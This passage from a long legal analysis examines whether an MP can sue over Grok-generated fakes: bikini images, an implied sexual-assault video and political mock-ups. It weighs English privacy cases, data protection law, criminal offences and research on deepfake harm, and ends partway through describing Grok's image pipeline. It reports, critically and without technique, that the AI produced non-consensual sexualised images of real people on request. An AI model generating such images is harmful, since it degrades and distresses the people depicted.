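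The judges disagreed about the result but agreed on the principles. Lord Nicholls's test was whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy "in respect of the disclosed facts". Baroness Hale called this a threshold. Once a claimant passed it, the court would weigh privacy against free expression, and she expected that publishers would very often win at that stage.

Lord Hope held that the judges below were wrong to ask whether an ordinary reader would have found the Mirror's story offensive. They should have asked what a reasonable person in Campbell's place would feel, faced with the same publicity. SpaceXSI's pleading, as Claims Journal quotes it, is about how the pictures would strike "reasonable and sensible persons viewing that content". If the company means that the viewers' disbelief settles the matter, it is making the same mistake. But it could still argue that a reasonable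 person in Asato's place would know that nobody believed the picture, and might therefore mind it less.

Four years later, in *Murray v Big Pictures* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Murray v Express Newspapers*, the Court of Appeal turned the test into a list of factors. A picture agency had secretly photographed the small son of the novelist J. K. Rowling in an Edinburgh street. The court held that judges must consider all the circumstances, including who the claimant is, what the claimant was doing and where, the nature and purpose of the intrusion, whether the claimant consented, how the intrusion affected the claimant, and how and why the publisher got the information. In *ZXC v Bloomberg* (2022), the Supreme Court used the same approach for a businessman under criminal investigation and held that people in his position can generally expect privacy until they are charged.

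Most of that list applies to a fake. Asato is a real person, she did not consent, and she says the pictures distressed her. Her solicitor said in Computer Weekly that the "very purpose" of such an image is to degrade its subject, which fits the factor about the purpose of the intrusion. But the questions of what she was doing and where can't be answered, because the pictured events never happened. This gap shows that judges designed the test for real events, but it need not defeat her claim, because the Court of Appeal treated the expectation of privacy as a broad question of fact for the trial judge.

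### Why photographs get special treatment

Lord Hope sided with Campbell because of the photographs. On the text alone, he would have considered the two sides about evenly balanced, and the newspaper would have won.

English judges have treated photographs with particular care since Douglas v Hello!, a long dispute over secret pictures of the wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann cited an early ruling in that dispute for the point that someone entitled to describe a scene in words is not necessarily entitled to publish a picture of it. The Court of Appeal gave the reason in a later ruling in the dispute, in 2005, saying that a photograph makes the viewer a spectator, and sometimes a voyeur.

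That description seems to fit the Grok pictures, and Asato's lawyers will presumably use it. But readers of Hello! saw the real couple at their wedding, whereas a viewer of the bikini picture sees Asato's face on a computer-generated body. The parties disagree about whether that viewer is intruding on Asato, so Douglas can't settle the question.

Lord Hoffmann's remarks on humiliation are more useful to Asato. He thought that widely publishing a photograph of someone "in a situation of humiliation or severe embarrassment" could infringe privacy even if the photographer took it in a public place. He relied on a European human rights case about Geoffrey Peck, whose image appeared on television after a street camera filmed him during a suicide attempt. The Grok video shows Asato in a situation of severe humiliation, even though she was never in it.

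Two other passages in Campbell make Asato's case harder. Baroness Hale said that England, unlike France and Quebec, does not recognise "a right to one's own image". She also said that Campbell would have had no complaint if the Mirror had shown her popping out for a bottle of milk. Asato therefore cannot win simply because somebody used her face, and has to show that the picture's content made it private.

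In the other passage, Baroness Hale described how prison staff had strip-searched a Mrs Wainwright and her disabled son when they came to visit another son, and how the common law was "powerless to protect them". England has no general right to sue for invasion of privacy, and a strip-search publishes nothing. Asato's remark to the Associated Press that nobody could "walk up to me in the street and strip me" is therefore a good moral comparison but an awkward legal one. She is better placed than Mrs Wainwright because Grok's account did publish something, but as well as proving that it violated her, she has to identify private information that somebody misused.

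### False stories about private matters

The Court of Appeal held in McKennitt v Ash (2006), published by The National Archives, that information can be private even if it is false. Niema Ash had written a book about her former friend Loreena McKennitt, a Canadian folk singer. Its last forty pages attacked McKennitt's conduct in a quarrel over £30,000 she had put towards a house, and the trial judge found nearly all their allegations untrue. Ash's barrister then argued that this defeated the privacy claim, because a false statement discloses nothing and McKennitt could have sued for libel.

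Lord Justice Buxton held that a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that a story is untrue, so long as its subject is private by its nature. He thought it "would not reflect well on our law" if that argument succeeded. Lord Justice Longmore agreed that the question is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false".

This defeats the simplest form of SpaceXSI's argument, that a picture can't be private because it is fake. It is less effective against the argument that nobody would believe the picture. Ash had presented her book as the truth, and her readers had little reason to doubt it. Her false allegations were also mixed with facts about a real loan and a real friendship, so readers learned some private information. By contrast, most of the pictures of Asato show nothing real except her face, which people can already see on television.

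Lord Hope had already left room for such a distinction in the House of Lords. The Mirror had made mistakes about how long and how often Campbell had been attending meetings, and had described her as arriving when she was leaving. He thought these mistakes trivial, but distinguished them from "inaccuracies that deprive the information of its intrusive quality". This is probably the most helpful sentence for SpaceXSI in the privacy cases. A picture of an MP expecting quintuplets is so far from the truth that it may not intrude on her privacy at all. Lord Hope did not explain how to tell when an inaccuracy has this effect, because the Mirror's mistakes plainly did not have it.

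The closest authority to Asato's situation is the High Court's *P & ors v. Quigley* (2008). In November 2007 Mark Quigley, who had fallen out with an organisation that had employed him, threatened to publish what he called a "novella" online. It would feature P, who was connected with the organisation, and her husband Q, its former chief executive, thinly disguised in sexual scenes he had made up. Mr Justice Eady accepted that the activities were imaginary but still found that publication would be "an unacceptable intrusion into a personal and intimate area of their lives", and banned it permanently. His original order covered "any information or purported information" about the couple's sexual conduct, thoughts or desires.

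P and Q won without showing that the novella contained any true facts about their sex lives, because its subject was enough to breach their privacy. If a written story can breach privacy by inventing sex, a realistic video that does so with a named woman seems at least as intrusive.

But Quigley is a weak precedent. The defendant had no lawyer, offered no defence to the privacy claim, and did not much mind the injunction. Nobody made SpaceXSI's current argument to the judge. Mr Justice Eady also called the stories "scurrilous allegations", which suggests he thought some readers might believe them. Another High Court judge would treat the decision with respect but could decline to follow it.

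### The Neighbours actors

SpaceXSI's best-known authority is a libel case. In 1995 Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, who played Madge and Harold in the Australian soap opera Neighbours, lost to the publisher of the News of the World. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the paper had printed pictures of their faces on bodies in pornographic poses, under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The article's text made clear that the actors had been put in a computer game without their knowledge.

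The Lords ruled on how libel law treats people who read only part of an article, not on whether obvious fakes are harmless. According to Tan (1995), in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*, the actors conceded that the article as a whole was not defamatory, but complained of harm to their reputation among people who saw only the headline and pictures. Lord Bridge answered that libel law gives each publication a single meaning, the one that an ordinary, reasonable reader, who does not stop at the headline, would take from all of it.

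The Lords never had to decide whether the pictures looked fake, because the article told readers that they were and the actors accepted that this explanation worked. Lord Bridge called such an explanation the "antidote" and thought its prominence could matter. The Court of Appeal had been more cautious, The Independent reported, and warned that an explanation in a less obvious place might not cure the libel. On X, the antidote would be Grok's name on the account and the user's request above the picture, but a saved copy of the picture would include neither.

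The actors were also suing a newspaper that had reported on the game, not the people who had made the pictures. The modern law on misuse of private information did not exist in 1995.

Even so, the reasoning behind Charleston is a serious argument for SpaceXSI if it applies to privacy. A libel damages someone's reputation by making people believe something false. If no reasonable reader believes it, the reputation is intact and there is nothing to compensate. The company would like a court to treat an unbelievable picture the same way.

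In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann described the purpose of privacy law as "the protection of human autonomy and dignity", including a person's control over who learns about her private life and her claim to other people's esteem. Esteem is close to reputation, so privacy law overlaps with defamation. But people can show contempt for a woman by passing round a sexual picture of her that they all know to be fake. Although their knowledge protects her from a false belief, it gives her no control over the picture.

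ZXC v Bloomberg gives Asato more support here. Bloomberg argued that news of an investigation does less harm than the lower courts had thought, because reasonable readers know a suspect is innocent until proved guilty, as libel law assumes they do. The Supreme Court refused to apply libel's reasonable reader test to privacy, because the test determines what a publication means, while a privacy case is concerned with how publication affects the claimant. The information about ZXC was true, so the case doesn't resolve every issue for Asato. But it makes it hard for SpaceXSI to argue that Charleston, a libel case, applies unchanged to privacy.

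The company might also object that Asato has brought the wrong kind of claim. In McKennitt, Lord Justice Buxton warned that a court could stop a privacy claim as an abuse if the claimant was really complaining about falsehood and wanted to avoid the rules of libel. SpaceXSI would struggle to combine this objection with its main argument, because if nobody could have believed the pictures, as it pleads, Asato had no libel claim to bring. Her complaint is also not about falsehood, but that the pictures sexualised her without her consent.

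### Whether an implausible picture conveys any information

Asato still has to show that the picture conveys "information" about her. Someone who looks at the fake bikini picture does not learn what her body is like, where she has been or what she has done. They recognise her face, which they could have seen on the news. They also learn that a stranger wanted to see her in a bikini, which is information about the stranger rather than about her.

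On a strict view, the claim fails because the picture is obviously fake. Lord Nicholls wrote of "disclosed facts", and a fake picture discloses none. Many American states let people sue over publicity that puts them in a "false light", but England has never adopted that rule, and Baroness Hale warned that the courts "will not invent a new cause of action". A cautious judge might sympathise with Asato and still think that Parliament should deal with fake images.

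On a broader view, privacy depends on the subject of the picture. McKennitt and Quigley both suggest that some subjects are private by nature, whether or not a particular claim about them is true. Sex and the naked body are the obvious examples. On this view, Asato is entitled to decide how much the public sees of her body and sex life, and a stranger who shows the public an invented image takes that decision from her.

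There are two practical reasons to prefer the broader view. If accuracy mattered, a court would have to assess it, and a woman suing over a fake nude might have to give evidence about how the picture compared with her body, which would be more intrusive than many of the pictures. Lord Justice Longmore had a milder form of this problem in mind in McKennitt when he told judges to be "chary of becoming side-tracked" into questions of truth. The strict view would also reward people for adding something absurd. A user could ask Grok for a pornographic picture of an MP with a penguin in the background, then argue that no sensible person would take it seriously.

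But the subject of a picture can't be the whole test either. If it were, every cartoon of a pregnant politician would cross the threshold, because pregnancy is a matter of health and health information is private by nature. It seems better to keep Lord Hope's distinction and ask whether the picture still intrudes, from the claimant's position, when everyone knows it is invented. An explicit picture usually would. The quintuplets picture probably wouldn't, because the joke depends on everyone knowing that there is no pregnancy. On this reading, implausibility is one of the circumstances to consider, but not a defence in every case. No court has adopted this reading yet, and the trial judge could reasonably choose either of the simpler views.

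### Free speech and mockery of politicians

When a court weighs privacy against freedom of expression, neither right has automatic priority. The House of Lords instead considered the kinds of speech and private information involved.

Baroness Hale ranked political speech highest, and included in it the disclosure of private facts about elected people that are relevant to their part in public life. Lord Hope added, drawing on European case law, that interfering with more intimate matters requires more serious reasons. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly distinguished reports that contribute to debate about politicians doing their jobs from reports of private life, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in McKennitt.

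Lord Hoffmann gave a hypothetical example that is relevant to Asato as an MP. He thought the press could report that a politician had appointed her lover to public office, but that publishing "salacious details or intimate photographs" would go too far. He was thinking of real photographs, which expose more than fake ones. However, the newspaper in his example had a real scandal to report, unlike the users who asked for images of Asato in a bikini.

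SpaceXSI's best free-speech authority is probably Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria (2007), a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. An Austrian politician had obtained a ban on exhibiting a painting by Otto Mühl, who had attached newspaper photographs of public figures' heads to painted naked bodies having sex. The court ruled by four votes to three that the ban breached freedom of expression. The majority considered the figures plainly unrealistic caricatures and thought a politician should show more tolerance of caricature. English judges must take Strasbourg rulings into account. This one is much closer to Asato's facts than Charleston is, because it involved a sexual fake of a politician and the judges gave weight to its being unrealistic.

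This close decision about a work of art in a Viennese gallery does not obviously protect a chatbot that responds to "put her in a bikini". Mühl painted the bodies crudely, in an artistic style, whereas Grok's pictures are meant to look like photographs. His painting also showed more than thirty people, and the politician was one of the less famous of them. The decision would help SpaceXSI much more with the swastika.

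Asato's public role also does more to justify criticism of her than to justify the pictures. She had campaigned against deepfake pornography before they appeared, and people are entitled to attack a campaigner, even nastily. Lord Hoffmann observed that, libel aside, the press may publish what is "trivial, spiteful or offensive" as long as it does not conflict with a protected interest. But a user could have argued that Asato was wrong about deepfakes without making a deepfake of her.

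### A bikini, an assault and a swastika

The outcome for the bikini picture is the hardest of the three to predict. Asato can argue that the user did not have her consent and that the exaggerated breasts suggest a sexual purpose. However, the picture reveals nothing true about her, and it shows clothing that people wear on crowded beaches. If a passer-by had photographed her in a bikini on such a beach, she might well have had no claim, and it would be odd to treat an invented picture as more private than a real one.

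Choice probably explains that oddity. A woman who wears a bikini to a beach has accepted that people there will see her in it. Asato was wearing ordinary clothes, and somebody used software to remove them. A judge who accepts this argument will probably find that the picture meets the threshold for a privacy claim, and will then find little to weigh against her privacy. A judge who thinks the argument amounts to a right to one's own image will dismiss the claim, because English law has no such right. The exaggerated anatomy won't decide the matter, since it makes the picture both less believable and more degrading.

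Asato has a much stronger claim over the assault video. It shows her in a sexually violent and extremely humiliating situation, and its makers started from footage of a real interview. The question is what a reasonable person in her position would feel. The video may well be "implausible" in the sense that few people would think it happened, but that is unlikely to comfort a woman in public life who watches a gang drug her and lift her skirt. Quigley supports her on the threshold. At the balancing stage, the video contributes nothing to any debate that somebody could not have said without it. If the court accepts that invented material can be private, this video is the item most likely to qualify.

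SpaceXSI should win on the swastika picture. An MP's political opinions are among the least private things about her, and the picture is an insulting comment on them. Asato would probably fail at the threshold, and if she passed it, SpaceXSI's free speech argument would be at its strongest because the picture is political speech. A picture that seriously suggested she was a Nazi might be libellous, but she has not sued for libel. If she had, Charleston would apply in full, because the court would ask what a reasonable viewer understood by the picture.

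The picture of Asato pregnant in a kitchen is a little less straightforward, because it concerns her body and seems to mock women generally. The five babies make it a joke. If a user had asked for a realistic picture of her leaving a clinic with an ordinary pregnancy, viewers might have believed it, which would give her a far better claim whether or not she was pregnant.

### Fake pictures as personal data

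SpaceXSI's argument about obvious fakes, as Reuters reports it, addresses the privacy claim. It would be less effective against the data protection claim, because data protection law covers information that relates to an identifiable living person, whether or not anybody expected privacy.

A picture of Asato that somebody made by naming her or attaching her photograph seems to meet the definition of personal data easily. In Nowak (2017), which concerned an Irish trainee accountant's exam script, the European Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. It also held that an examiner's comments on the script were the candidate's personal data, so the category covers more than hard facts. English courts still generally follow European rulings from that time. The Grok pictures are linked to Asato by content, since they show her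 face, by purpose, since users wanted pictures of her in particular, and by effect, since the pictures upset her.

SpaceXSI could argue that a generated body is not information about anybody, and that the image is no more closely linked to Asato than a cartoon is to its subject. That is a fair point about the finished image, but the system also had to use a real photograph or video of her to make it. That source material was already personal data, and copying it into an image model and altering it was processing. Even if a court held that the quintuplets picture contained no information about Asato, using her photograph to make it would still need a legal basis. Whether SpaceXSI or the user has to show that basis depends on who was the controller.

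The accuracy principle also suggests that false information can be personal data. According to JURIST, Asato relies on Article 5 of the UK GDPR, which includes a duty to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. A duty to correct false data would make little sense if false data were not personal data. The position in data protection law is therefore roughly the same as the one the Court of Appeal reached in McKennitt, though the reasoning is different.

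Asato would find it harder to prove a breach of the accuracy principle. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats data as inaccurate when it is incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact. The swastika picture is not really an assertion of fact, and an obvious fake misleads nobody, so SpaceXSI's argument is fairly strong here. But it applies only to this one duty. A picture that misleads nobody can still be unfair to the person in it, and its maker still needs a lawful basis. Accuracy would also give Asato a poor remedy for the pictures that do mislead, because she wants them removed, and a label reading "AI-generated" might be enough to correct the inaccuracy.

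A picture's falsity causes the most difficulty under Article 9, which covers data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" health or a person's sex life. The European Court of Justice ruled in Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023) that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct. The ruling came after Brexit, so an English judge may consider it but need not follow it. If the judge followed it, Asato could answer the objection that the sexual pictures are false.

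Asato would still have to show that the images reveal or concern something Article 9 protects. The Meta case was about conclusions a company might draw from people's browsing, which somebody might act on even if they were wrong. No one would conclude from the swastika that Asato was a fascist, so it is hard to see what it reveals. The word "concerning" is broader, and an explicit picture of a named woman could concern her sex life even if she never did what it shows. The assault video fits less well, because a sexual assault is a crime against the victim and it would be strange to call it part of her sex life. A bikini picture probably falls outside Article 9.

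Data protection law has its own free speech exemption, which frees journalism and artistic work from many of the rules. To qualify, the controller must be processing the data with a view to publication and must reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest. A newspaper editor who prints a doctored picture of a minister can say that he considered the public interest and held that belief. Grok's account posted pictures automatically, so SpaceXSI would have trouble naming anyone who held that belief about the pictures of Asato when they were posted.

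### The criminal definition of a fake intimate image

Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Asato's lawyers cite, already makes it a criminal offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult if that person has not consented and the creator does not reasonably believe they have. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, but not really be one. It must also appear to show the person as an adult and in an intimate state.

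"Appears to be" could describe how the image looks, so that a photorealistic picture counts even if it is labelled. It could also describe what a viewer would conclude. SpaceXSI could then argue that its pictures fall outside the definition because sensible people would understand them as fictitious "rather than as realistic images", in the words of its defence.

The structure of the offence favours the first meaning. A person commits it by creating the image and need not show it to anyone. Often the only viewer will be the man who made it, who knows it is fake. If the offence required a viewer to mistake the image for a real photograph, it would hardly ever apply to the conduct Parliament was trying to stop. A crude drawing or a stick figure would still fall outside it because those do not look like photographs. Implausible events do not take a photorealistic image outside it, and the chloroform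 video appears to be a film however unlikely its plot.

The definition of an intimate state is less helpful to Asato. It covers a person doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, including parts covered only by underwear or see-through clothing. The definition includes underwear but not swimwear, so an opaque bikini of ordinary size probably falls outside it, even though it covers about as much as underwear does. A prosecutor could argue that a very small bikini leaves part of the breasts or buttocks exposed, or that the pose was sexual. The video has a better chance of qualifying, because it implies a sexual assault and a lifted skirt may show underwear. The political pictures do not meet the definition.

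The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, as Computer Weekly notes. Unlike section 66E, this offence was already in force when Grok made the pictures, but it uses the same idea of an intimate state, so it has the same problem with bikinis.

Neither offence gives her a right to damages, but a judge deciding what privacy a reasonable person can expect may still find them persuasive. Parliament has made it a crime to create a fake intimate image, even for the creator's own use. It has therefore accepted that such an image can wrong the person shown even when nobody believes it is real, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that an obvious fake can never intrude on privacy. The offences could also matter to the data protection claim, because a controller that commits a crime by using someone's data is not using it lawfully.

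SpaceXSI can use the same definition to defend the bikini pictures. It might argue that Parliament considered which fake images should be crimes and drew the line at underwear, so judges should not use privacy law to move it. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. Criminal offences need narrow definitions because people can go to prison for them, whereas civil law regularly gives a remedy for conduct that is not a crime. For example, the Mirror committed no offence by photographing Naomi Campbell in the street, but it still had to pay her.

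## Whether viewers' knowledge that an image is fake reduces the harm

SpaceXSI's argument about obvious fakes assumes that a picture does its subject little harm if viewers can tell it is fake. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, but mostly with pornographic fakes or fake confessions, which are quite different from a picture of an MP in a bikini. Their work is relevant to how serious the wrong was, and therefore to damages. It can't settle whether Asato had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the judge has to decide on the facts of her case.

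### Labels on sexual deepfakes

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without the subject's consent, varying whether the videos were labelled as fictional. The label made the conduct seem substantially less wrong for non-pornographic videos, but not for pornographic ones. Participants considered the pornographic videos extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted their makers to face criminal punishment.

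In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Only a real image exposes the victim's actual body, but the public apparently cares less about that difference than SpaceXSI's argument suggests.

These results partly help and partly hurt Asato's case. The swastika and quintuplets pictures are not pornographic, so the label finding favours SpaceXSI on those. The bikini pictures fall between the two categories, because they sexualise her without showing her naked. The study compared pornography with videos of things like illegal drug use, so it cannot show which category people would put the bikini pictures in. The chloroform video contains no nudity either, but most people would presumably see an implied sexual assault as closer to pornography.

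Few researchers seem to have repeated the label test. Döring and Le's (2026) overview of research on deepfake pornography gives the victim's gender, age and fame as examples of what some experiments have varied, and does not mention labels. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) presented short invented cases to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States and examined how judgments changed with the target's identity, the target's relationship to the maker and the use of the content. The *Deepfake Privacy* result therefore seems to be one of very few of its kind, and it dates from 2021, when far fewer people had seen an AI-made picture of anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also states that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm, but this is an expert judgment, not a new experimental result.

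Asato could use the attitude research to answer any suggestion that a sexual fake is trivial if it is labelled. But the research would be a poor guide to the size of an award. Eaton (2025) varied the victim's gender and race in the same three countries, and participants thought that men suffered less than women, and Black women less than white or Asian women. A court that set damages by public opinion would adopt those prejudices.

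### Warnings and what viewers go on to believe

Other experiments measure how a fake affects viewers' opinions of the person in it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a fake video of a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The first two experiments also had a control group, who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession.

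The table gives the share of viewers who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Fake video, no warning | Fake video, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 40 of 75 (53%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Second | 32 of 37 (86%) | 16 of 34 (47%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Third | 49 of 56 (88%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | – |

The warnings only partly worked. Some viewers may have disbelieved them, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake. Of these 129 viewers across the three experiments, 64 still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

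The study's design may partly explain this surprising result. The official and the influencer were invented characters, and participants knew almost nothing else about them. Participants who treated the exercise as a story could reasonably have taken the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such explanations. Viewers who see a fake of a real MP have other information about her.

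Experiments with real politicians partly fill that gap. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes one in which Americans saw either a genuine speech by Nancy Pelosi or an altered video of her apparently sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. Dutch participants saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, ranting against immigrants. The researchers chose messages that contradicted what each politician was known for, which makes these fakes "implausible" in something like SpaceXSI's sense. The politicians' reputations suffered even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

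*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) is more favourable to SpaceXSI. In its experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, but journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. Grok's name on the account might have some of the same effect on X, but not for copies posted elsewhere.

All these experiments test harm to reputation using videos that make some claim about what a person said or did. The image of Asato pregnant with quintuplets isn't meant to be believed, so a warning has little to correct. Ridicule can still lower a person's standing without creating a false belief. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025), an article on English privacy law, cites a study in which people thought worse of someone after watching satire of them than after watching direct criticism. It also cites older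 psychological research in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" hurt Jeanie's reputation about as much as saying that she did.

At trial, this research could support a claim that fakes do some damage to a politician's standing even when viewers know they are fake. It could equally support SpaceXSI's answer that a clear label reduces the damage. It can't be used to estimate the effect of 21 posts on one MP. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the field, reports that very few researchers have made realistic fakes of their own. Some used existing YouTube videos, which participants might already have seen, and others asked people to imagine a deepfake. The review therefore warns that the results may not reflect how strongly better fakes would influence people.

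### What people in the pictures describe

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in June 2024 with 15 Australians who had been the targets of sexualised deepfakes and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to share them. Eleven of the 15 targets were women.

Some of what the targets described did not depend on whether anyone was fooled. A woman whom the researchers call Poppy said she felt "really violated" and "really exposed". Others talked about losing control of their image, because they could never be sure that every copy was gone. Several stopped posting photographs or withdrew from social life. These accounts fit Asato's complaint, which is about consent, and her experience of finding posts still online months later.

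But much of the distress did depend on the images looking real. A woman called Taylor found her likeness on a fake page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. When she told one of her managers that it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". Another woman, Emilia, said the experience was hard because "no one knew that it was a fake photo". Flynn and colleagues treat the burden of proving that a picture is fake as one of the main harms that distinguish deepfakes from real intimate images. Despite the paper's title, this part helps SpaceXSI. If the pictures of Asato are as obviously fake as the company pleads, she did not have to prove they were fake, and a court could award her less than it would award someone in Taylor's position.

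The perpetrators' accounts show how little they thought about the harm. One, Louis, remembered assuming that "no one's going to get hurt" and that it was "just a bit of banter". An image can be a joke between friends and still humiliate the woman in it, so the maker's amusement is weak evidence that the image is harmless.

Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that interviews with fifteen volunteers cannot show how common these harms are. The interviews can show a judge that the distress Asato describes is a recognised reaction, but she will need her own evidence to prove how much she suffered. The study covered nude, sexually explicit and "otherwise intimate" images without separating their effects, so it cannot establish whether a bikini picture hurts less than a nude one.

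For women in public life, the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. *We must fight the deepfake future* (Huxford, 2025) reports that Penny Mordaunt, a former Conservative cabinet minister, told the BBC she had been a victim of deepfake pornography. Keren-Paz describes Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations after a fake sexual video of her spread online. Ayyub later said that she had censored herself "quite a bit out of necessity". Keren-Paz uses her case to show that a known fake still does harm, citing her remark that she "could tell it wasn't actually me". But that remark doesn't show whether the people who shared the video or joined in the abuse that followed also knew it was fake.

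*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) provides better evidence on that point. It found that other people were more likely to blame and morally judge women, even when they knew the content was fake. The effect may well be weaker in Britain, where norms about women's reputations are less strict. Still, the study shows how a fake can lower a woman's standing without misleading anyone.

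### Deception or loss of control

Philosophers disagree about whether viewers' beliefs are central to what makes a deepfake wrong. On one account, a deepfake harms its subject by deceiving people about her. The best argument for this compares deepfakes with cartoons. A newspaper can print a drawing of a naked president without his consent, and few people would say that it violates his rights. The drawing uses his likeness and humiliates him, much as a deepfake would, but nobody thinks it records a real event. If lack of consent were enough to make a picture wrong, the cartoon would be wrong too. Keren-Paz, who favours liability for sexual fakes that everyone recognises as fake, accepts that a claim people know to be false presumably does less harm, and that punishing such images risks censoring opinion.

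On the other account, the subject loses control over how others depict her. For De Ruiter (2021), the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is that they portray people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, defends a related view with a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures that a woman has put online. She can never find out, and no one but him can ever see it. The deepfake deceives no one and has no effect on her life, yet Öhman expects most people to think the man has done something wrong.

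Kirkpatrick explains this by comparing it to a forged cheque. Suppose you owe someone £50, and he steals your chequebook and writes himself a cheque for that amount. He has received only what you owed him, but he has still wronged you, because the payment was yours to authorise. In the same way, the maker of a deepfake makes a decision about someone's face and body that was hers to make. On this view, a drawing is different because it interprets a person, whereas a deepfake uses her actual features to create a performance she never gave.

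That is a good reply to the cartoon argument, but it applies very broadly. Grok also used Asato's face for the quintuplets picture, so that picture would seem to be wrong on Kirkpatrick's reasoning too, and English law gives nobody a general right to their own image. Kirkpatrick also concedes that argument alone won't persuade people who see a private deepfake as no worse than a sexual fantasy. More awkwardly for Asato, Kirkpatrick doubts that a right to privacy captures the wrong, although the privacy categories in question are American. And if the wrong requires no harm, a court has a reason to find for the claimant but no guide to how much to award.

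Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, takes a position between the two accounts, with Grok's bikini pictures in mind. Fisher argues that a realistic image can manipulate emotions and humiliate its subject even when viewers know it is fake. Realism would then matter even if nobody were deceived, which would explain why a photorealistic bikini picture seems worse than a sketch of the same scene. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it fits Asato's pictures better than the research on pornography does.

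Keren-Paz discusses a case that closely resembles Asato's. In 2015 a leaflet for a concert in Israel showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, wearing an armband that looked something like a swastika. Keren-Paz considers the armband a fair, if vile, comment on her politics, and sees the undressing as an attack on her as a woman. That distinction seems right for Asato's pictures too, and it does not depend on whether viewers believed the images were real. But Shaked became a minister a few months later, and her spokesperson merely wished the publishers "good mental health". A picture can degrade a politician without visibly harming her career, so Asato would probably do better to base her claim for damages on distress and indignity than on lost reputation.

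## How Grok turns a request into a picture, and who decides what

If the wrong in a deepfake is taking control of someone's likeness, it matters who took control. SpaceXSI pleads that it did not determine what users typed, but typing was only the first step in making a Grok picture, and xAI's software carried out most of the remaining steps.

xAI does not seem to have published a full description of the image tool that ran on X in January 2026. The sequence below draws on public posts, xAI's documents about related products, and what the parties have said about the case.

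| Step | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a person and asking for a change | The user | The request was usually a public post |
| Writing the standing instructions | xAI | Published prompts, which may not cover the image tool |
| Interpreting and rewriting the request | xAI's language model | Documents on related products, and an admission that Asato reports |
| Supplying the source picture | The user, or possibly Grok | Clear if the user replied to a photograph, otherwise unknown |
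| Generating the picture or video | xAI's image or video model, guided by the request | How such models work in general |
| Filtering | xAI | Documents on related products, and allegations in lawsuits |
| Posting | Grok's account on X, or the user from the Grok app | Public posts, and a Dutch court document |

### The request and the photograph

Lawfare reports that when a user tagged Grok under a woman's photograph, the altered picture appeared in the same thread and she got a notification. According to OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*, a South Carolina woman who is suing xAI in the United States says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found the next morning that Grok had used it to make a new image of her.

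The user therefore chose the victim and the general idea of the image. The company's side has stressed this since the scandal began. On 3 January, X used its safety account to blame users for prompting Grok to make child sexual abuse material and to threaten them with suspension, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

But the company chose to let people edit a stranger's photograph, when it could have limited them to pictures they had posted themselves. It also had some warning of what users would do, because people had been using Grok's X account to make sexually explicit deepfakes of real people since the summer of 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. The December feature seems to have made this easier.

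Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) describes a second route, an "Edit image with Grok" option on photographs across X that sent the user to Grok's own app or website. Offlimits, a Dutch anti-abuse organisation, took xAI and X to court in Amsterdam in February. It isn't publicly known which route produced each of the pictures of Asato, and several later steps depend on which one was used.

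### The standing instructions

xAI writes Grok's system prompts and publishes some of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the company describes them as being for its chat assistant and "the @grok bot on X".

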